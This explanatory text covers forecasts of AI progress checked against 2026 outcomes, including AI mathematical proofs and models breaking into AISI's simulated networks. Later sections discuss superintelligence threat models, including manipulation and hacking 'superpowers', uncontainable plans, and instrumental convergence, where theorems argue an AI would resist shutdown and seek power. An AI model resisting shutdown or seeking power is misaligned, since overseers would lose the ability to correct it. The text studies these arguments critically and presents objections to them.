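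An AI proof can be short from the start, as the one for the invariant subspace problem was. When a globe spins, its axis and the flat plane through its equator stay in place. Each is an invariant subspace, a smaller part of the space that the motion maps into itself. The problem asks whether something similar must exist for every operator (a kind of transformation) of a certain well-behaved type on an infinite-dimensional space called a Hilbert space. Mathematicians had worked on this for decades. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built operators without invariant subspaces on other, less regular spaces, so a counterexample was at least a familiar kind of answer.

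*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes a five-page paper signed by Claude that Anthropic posted on 2 December. The paper constructs an operator on a Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

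Claude wrote this paper 12 days after the release of a Riemann proof that it could not explain in 250,000 pages. Both came from Anthropic's models, so the company's methods do not always lead to unreadable proofs. The difference probably depends largely on the problems. Disproving a claim about every operator requires only describing one exception and showing that it works, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to rule out any exception among infinitely many zeros.

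## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

In the summer of 2025, the median expert on a large panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes about a year later. For most surprises, nobody recorded beforehand how likely they seemed. Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction websites do record probabilities in advance, so anyone can check them against the outcome.

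### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change.

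*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how the organisers collected the forecasts. Participants first worked alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined group debated the questions again before each person submitted new forecasts. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only forecasts made by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

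By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
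| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to grade language models' answers:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

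Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. If no AI system had reached the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

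A reasonable forecast can still get a terrible score once, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in every 43 cases. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they are not independent, because better language models raised all four results.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt in 2021, in which professional forecasters also greatly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts did even worse than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contests but better in the 2022 tournament, so neither group is reliably more accurate.

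Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and carbon removal, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon removal.

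Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, or even one that assumed no change. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so it helps little in deciding whose long-term predictions to trust.

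AI systems may now forecast about as well as people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could not be reliably told apart from superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from 2024. Even if the institute is right, these systems may be no better than people at predicting AI progress.

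### Predictions about the Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a permanent panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered its question about the prize problems. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

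Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. One expert with a low forecast quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. OpenAI's proof appeared 20 months after Hassabis's statement and 15 months after the president's. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although his prediction was about Google DeepMind's own work.

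The panel's forecasts are difficult to score. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, a question that Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, discusses in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication, so a proof published in 2026 can't count by the deadline. If the answer is no, the experts' forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect. If the question had been whether AI would produce a correct proof by then, and it did, the same forecast would score 0.81.

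Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. If the Clay Institute accepts one of the new proofs by 2030, and a panel of mathematicians agrees that AI's contribution was essential, Mayland will score 0.36 and the median expert 0.64. The Institute may not accept a proof by then, because it took more than seven years to award its only prize so far. Some of the experts' low forecasts may also have reflected this delay rather than doubts about AI.

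Users of the prediction website Metaculus also expected a longer wait. In November 2024, they gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one of the problems before July 2025, in response to clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. They were right to think this unlikely. By June 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and the question requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. But peer review is very unlikely to take nine years, so most of the gap between 2026 and 2035 is probably because forecasters underestimated AI.

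A third question, *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), was about who would solve the next problem instead of when. In November 2025, the website's users gave AI a 38% chance. They had apparently thought a good deal about AI mathematicians but expected people to solve it first.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters do better over shorter periods, at least on tests that already exist. At the end of 2024, 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025 in a survey. Most who worked in AI had little experience, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

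| Measure | Value when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
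| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. While the survey was running, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the top score to 24%, so people who responded later had much less of the rise left to predict.

The same people gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for hacking, 65% for acting on their own, and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, about 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, but they gave too little weight to the question's other condition, that a model could help people with basic training create a known threat.

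In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and five that she gave about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, checked these forecasts in August. By then, several systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, one had finished a Pokémon game at roughly the pace of a ten-year-old, and one could probably make a simple story game. All three tasks were on the likely list. AI had also found mathematical results worthy of a leading journal, which was on the unlikely list, although it may not have been able to write the papers by itself.

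Cotra's probabilities implied about five successes by December, and AI had three or four by August, so her forecast was holding up reasonably well. Her errors were mostly about which tasks AI would manage first. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, but it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

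Cotra's forecast for software failed much sooner. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes in January, and Cotra expected 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

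### From a small network to a hardened one

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which investigated Mythos 5's attack, also tests whether models can break into whole simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one such test, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

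The AI Security Institute (AISI) then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no way in that AISI had left deliberately. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

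AISI does not appear to have published a probability for this result beforehand. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) quotes AISI as having expected the test to last "for a lot longer". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If so, the error was perhaps only a few months, but because the test was new, those months were the entire time it had been expected to remain unsolved.

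AISI's own trend had already proved too slow. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on substantially exceeded both rates. AISI had never offered the trend as a prediction, and nobody could have used it to predict when a model would solve Zero Energy, because it came from separate, narrower tasks.

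Hacking ability may have improved less abruptly than the jump from no successes to constant success suggests. A model that gets nine-tenths of the way through a network still fails, just as a nearly perfect answer earned no marks in some of the language-model tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a range of other hacking challenges. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, compared with 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither solved any in the hardest category. Someone who saw those results would expect Astra to do much better than Sol on a new network, but probably not to succeed every time.

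### Abilities that came late or remain weak

Some forecasts of AI have been far too optimistic. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing the human brain does and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040.

Ordinary paid work has also proved harder for AI than mathematics. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that broke into Zero Energy in every attempt. Even the best agent still failed at more than half the projects, but a forecast based on the 2.5% score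 that freelancers were safe for many years would also have been badly wrong.

OpenAI's research agents have improved more slowly. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. They were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. Still, OpenAI said in September that it had met its target of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

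The difference between fields seems to depend partly on how easily a computer can check the work. A computer can run software or check a proof in Lean, but it can't determine whether guests enjoyed a wedding. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having expected models to handle easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. The actual figure seemed to be about 20 times.

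Cotra points out that forecasters prefer milestones that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. A record based on test scores may therefore make progress look more complete than it is. But forecasts of real-world measures such as revenue can also be too low. In the survey for 2025, even people who expected unusually rapid progress predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

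### Current timelines

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the mathematical results of the autumn. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

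The panel also predicted the length of task that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

People who follow AI closely tend to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project estimates when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In early 2026, it moved one of its main forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again shortened its timelines slightly.

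The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. This inference depends on whether AI research is more like proving theorems, where a computer can check each attempt, than like the tasks OpenAI's agents still usually fail at.

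In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. According to Epoch AI, Erdil differs from forecasters with shorter timelines partly because he thinks test scores are weaker evidence of progress towards replacing human workers.

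Even Erdil's estimate is far more aggressive than the panel's. The median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 assuming it arrives this century, or roughly 20% without that assumption. Erdil gives the same probability to a more capable system by 2029. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because the panel's definition includes a limit on cost and Erdil spoke after the autumn's proofs.

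### Wrong dates and unasked questions

The Olympiad forecasts were wrong about timing. Everyone in the 2022 tournament could imagine an AI system winning a gold medal, and most expected one to do so eventually. The mistake with Zero Energy was also about timing, since AISI built the network because it expected models to improve. Forecasters can correct this kind of mistake by predicting earlier dates, and the expert panel has begun to expect larger effects from AI by 2040 than it expected in 2025.

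Some members of that panel made a different mistake about the prize problems. They argued that language models could only recombine known techniques, and that solving such a problem would take deep conceptual breakthroughs or an entirely new kind of AI. They could imagine AI solving one, but ruled out the kind of system that later did. They were wrong about what language models can do, so a later date would not have fixed their forecast. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis relied on many familiar ingredients, which suggests that they may also have overestimated how many new concepts a famous problem needs.

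Other surprises, such as the effects of training on insecure code, never became forecasting questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that tournaments need clear, measurable questions, which do not reflect how messy real situations are. Broader questions can help a little. For example, the panel's question covered every remaining prize problem, so its members did not have to guess that Navier–Stokes would be first. A question about whether fine-tuning would produce any serious and unexpected change in behaviour might have covered the insecure-code result, but its judges would have had to agree on what counted as unexpected.

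## Proposed lists of superhuman abilities and the limits on them

Forecasters can assign a probability only to an event that someone has thought of. Several writers have tried to list the abilities a superintelligence could have, and others have tried to establish its limits. No superintelligence exists to test, so these writers reason from what is known about minds, physics and human institutions.

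### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could fit about nine years of continuous thought into an eight-hour day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person, and thinks better.

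The first two forms extend human abilities, since people already think and work in groups. OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about a century of work for one agent. Human mathematicians could in principle put in a century of work too.

Only the quality of its thinking could give an AI abilities that no number of people could match, however long they had. Bostrom points out that some people of otherwise normal intelligence cannot recognise a tune. All humans may similarly lack mental abilities that have no name because no one has ever had them. This possibility is hard to rule out or to use as the basis for a forecast.

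Bostrom argues that a system with any one of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a strong lead in one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage, just as modest leads in technology have given some human groups a decisive advantage over others.

### Six strategic abilities

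Bostrom also lists six abilities that would help a system gain influence over the world. He calls each one a "superpower" when a system is far better at it than people are.

| Ability | What people already do | What might be new in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Design and train AI systems | Redesigning one's own mind |
| Strategising | Plan and forecast | Nothing obvious |
| Social manipulation | Persuade, bargain and deceive | Ways to influence people that nobody has discovered |
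| Hacking | Find and exploit flaws in software | Nothing obvious |
| Technology research | Invent and test devices | Devices that use unknown physical effects |
| Economic productivity | Do paid intellectual work | Nothing obvious |

Most of the abilities on the list, apart from those involving computers, were already familiar in the Renaissance. The evidence is strongest for hacking, since GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in every run it completed. Vincent Ginis of VUB, a university in Brussels, quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Ginis expects persuasion to improve in the same way.

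Persuasion may be harder to learn than hacking, because a hacker knows at once whether a password worked, while a persuader may never find out what changed someone's mind. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* finds weak support for several well-known principles of persuasion. In one experiment, people's tendency to return a favour had diminished significantly after a week. This weak support could mean either that a machine has a great deal left to discover about persuasion or that few reliable techniques exist.

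The six abilities also do not have to arrive together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it.

### Sotala's analysis of human expertise

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) starts with research on human experts. Experts accumulate patterns, which they use to recognize what matters in a situation and to simulate what will happen next. A firefighter planning a rescue might imagine attaching a harness at different points, and reject those that would put too much force on the person. Sotala assumes that a machine would also need pattern recognition and simulation, and asks how far each could improve.

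People's mental simulations are small, with about three causes and six steps. One professor forecast Poland's move to a market economy using inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A machine with a larger working memory could include that reluctance and thousands of other factors.

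A superintelligent AI might not need to consider thousands of factors to forecast better than people. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other contestants predicted events 100 days ahead, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors. If a small improvement in method can triple the useful range of a forecast, people are unlikely to be close to the limit of how far ahead events can be predicted.

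Pattern recognition depends on feedback. Weather forecasters become good at their jobs because they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether it was right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. This suggests machines will surpass people first where feedback is quick and clear. Sotala wrote in 2016 that combining theorem provers with learned intuition about which steps to try might eventually produce superhuman mathematicians. The proofs of autumn 2026 fit that prediction well, although he gave no date.

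Better tools can also make a field more predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and by 2015 a program could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. Sotala therefore thinks a machine might master some fields where human experts do no better than novices.

Almost every ability in Sotala's analysis extends a human one. A superintelligence would respond to events faster and better than its opponents, as a strong chess player does without having worked out the whole game beforehand. Sotala considers it impossible to plan for every contingency, as fictional masterminds do. The analysis relies partly on machines developing roughly humanlike mental patterns, but they do not always do so. For example, one neural network adds numbers by using rotations.

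### Regularities that nobody has found

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any list people could write today would omit the decisive abilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence could exploit regularities that nobody has discovered, especially in poorly understood areas such as the human mind.

*Strong uncontainability* states a similar idea more precisely. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use plans that people would not expect to work even after reading them, because the plans rely on causes people cannot yet model. The design of the air conditioner would have been such a plan for medieval people. The ability to use such plans would be new in kind to the people facing it.

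The argument for expecting such plans is largely historical. People in the 10th century did not know the physics behind many later solutions to their problems, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know everything important. However, people have tested some areas, such as ordinary chemistry, so thoroughly that surprises there are unlikely. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, which would make that absence harder to explain.

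The historical argument makes it reasonable to expect some surprises, but it doesn't help predict which ones. It also doesn't show that people would stay baffled by them, although nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have abilities that it couldn't explain to people at all.

People can foresee some inventions without knowing how to make them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew this was physically possible because DNA stores information using about 50 atoms per bit. A modern two-terabyte memory card is far less dense than Feynman's cube, but much closer to it than to the computers of his day.

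Yudkowsky and Soares reason about tiny machines in the same way. Algae are solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day, so such factories are possible, and human engineers have already made many materials stronger than those in living things. This is good evidence about what physics allows, but not about how hard the engineering would be. Birds, for example, showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* separates the claim that matter can in principle be arranged in almost any way from the claim that a superintelligence could easily rearrange it with modest resources.

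### Instrumental convergence

These lists concern what a system could do, whereas instrumental convergence is an argument about what it would choose to do, even if nobody knew its goals. Similarly, someone who sees a stranger checking in for an international flight can guess that the stranger has a passport without knowing the destination.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while off. He argued that it would also try to get more computing power. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed five aims that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

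If the argument is correct, it applies even when an agent's goal is unknown, a case where Vingean uncertainty is of little use. *The problem* (2025), an essay from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, takes a similar approach. It accepts that nobody today can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but argues that most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people. If so, being unable to predict the specifics would be no reason to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely.

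Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) put part of the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A simple case shows how it works:

1. A machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others.
2. Give each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn in the same way.
3. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best.
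4. In three cases out of four, the best outcome is one that the machine can reach only by staying on.

If staying on gave the machine 99 options, it would be the right choice 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for a large class of environments. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and show that the best course of action for most goals tends to preserve it.

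### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

The calculation depends on how one counts the outcomes. The world carries on after a machine is switched off. If the machine cares about what happens then, switching it off can lead to many different outcomes, so the advantage of staying on could shrink or disappear.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. Such an agent would lean towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. Gallow found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument supports Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad also argued that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that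 AI systems would try to disempower humanity.

Developers don't choose goals at random either. Training on human writing makes some characters much more likely than others, as the experiments with insecure code showed. This also weakens the argument in *The problem*, because even if most possible goals are bad, we can infer little from that about which goals training is likely to produce.

Some later theorems respond to these objections. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to agents that do not always act optimally, provided that changing their target easily redirects their behaviour. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent would probably avoid being switched off when it faced the choice in a new situation. But they had to assume how training selects among those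 goals, which nobody can yet predict.

Even a correct theorem about keeping options open would not show that a system would seize power. Almost everyone would find more money useful, but few people rob banks, partly because they would probably be caught and partly because they think it is wrong. A superintelligence might have little reason to fear being caught, so its conduct would depend more on whether it had something like a moral objection. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to be wary of a powerful agent with far-reaching goals, but it can't justify near-certainty that a particular system would seize power.

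### Chaos and the value of precision

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything and all the forces of nature, and so could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why even a very close approximation to this knowledge would not be enough. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error is multiplied by *g* at every step, a forecast stays useful for about this many steps:

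steps = log(largest tolerable error / initial error) / log *g*

Suppose that an error in an object's position grows tenfold at each step, and that a forecast is useless once it is wrong by more than 10 centimetres. Someone who measures the starting position to within a millimetre can predict two steps ahead. Measuring a million times more precisely, to within a nanometre, extends this to eight steps. Another million-fold improvement would add only six more.

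Heninger (2023) gives a physical example in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculating that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. By the same formula, measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

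*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests a simpler system, in which each value is found by squaring the previous one and subtracting 1.9. Cutting the initial error by a factor of a million extended the forecast from 49 seconds to 74. The paper also cites research that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data. It concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

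That conclusion is too strong. The paper itself notes that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. Its other main evidence is that the chess program Stockfish gains less and less from searching more positions, but diminishing returns from one method do not limit what another can achieve. AlphaZero beat Stockfish by evaluating positions differently.

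Much about chaotic systems also remains predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Madrid on a particular day next July, but anyone with climate records can estimate the number of wet days. In some chaotic systems, even the statistics change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

### Steering a chaotic system

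Readers who replied to *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that intelligent agents do not usually have to predict chaotic systems. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and people cope with unpredictable weather by building roofs.

Predicting the object's position is much harder than controlling it. To predict the position in the tenfold example to within 10 centimetres after 20 steps, an observer would have to know the starting point to within 10⁻²¹ metres, about a millionth of the width of a proton. An agent that could measure the object's position to within one centimetre and correct it at every step could keep the object within 10 centimetres indefinitely.

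Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, because a small push has large effects. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which is two rods joined end to end. Its swinging can be chaotic, but rapid vibration can make it stand upright. A reader commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says more generally that the instability that makes such systems hard to predict also makes control over them powerful.

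But steering a system requires repeated access to it. If the agent loses contact, errors grow again, and opponents who can observe and respond more often may undo its work. Opponents can also base their decisions on random numbers that the agent cannot predict or influence.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder to control a person precisely over the long term. One of their readers suggested that a retreat into nature might be enough to free someone from a manipulator's influence. Others replied that humans already manipulate one another very successfully. Swindlers cannot predict their victims' thoughts either, but they can see when a victim hesitates and change the story.

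### Proved and conjectured limits

The loss of precision in a chaotic system follows mathematically once we know how fast errors grow. Turing's result on the halting problem is also a theorem, and no amount of intelligence will overturn it. The law that nothing travels faster than light rests on a vast number of observations, so it is extremely secure but not proved mathematically.

Other supposed limits rest mainly on people's failure to get past them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one until two AI models refuted it. Another was chess masters' confidence that with an extra rook they could beat any opponent. When someone claims that a superintelligence could not do something, it is worth asking whether the claim rests on a proof or only on people's failed attempts.

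*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* applies this to the claim that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. This claim is very hard to prove, because any argument for it must also allow for continued human progress. But nobody has measured how much structure remains to be found, so opponents of the claim cannot show that there is much.

A proved limit may also be irrelevant in practice. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that without the key, nobody can decipher a message encrypted with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. But a thief who photographs the key can decipher the message. A limit on an abstract problem constrains a superintelligence only if it has to solve that problem to reach its goal.

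### Slow experiments and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that a system that solves problems very quickly may still have to wait for people. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They think AI might automate AI research without this necessarily leading to superintelligence.

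Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives the historical precedent of factories, which took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work instead of just replacing the steam engine.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this argument. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the limit to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast. Similarly, if a medicine takes ten years to develop and trials and approval take nine of them, a system that did all the other work instantly would save one year.

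They answer that an intelligent system would also work on the remaining hour. It could extract more from existing data, run many experiments at once or replace a slow test with a faster one. It could also build something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this when they programmed the GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used relativity and one that did not. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, largely because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment.

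The genome example supports a modest version of the claim, since the project still took 13 years. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that most of what a system would need to learn about tiny machines is specific to them, so unrelated experiments could not supply it. The time that better thinking can save probably varies widely by field. Mathematics needs no experiments, which is one reason the results of autumn 2026 may be a poor guide to medicine.

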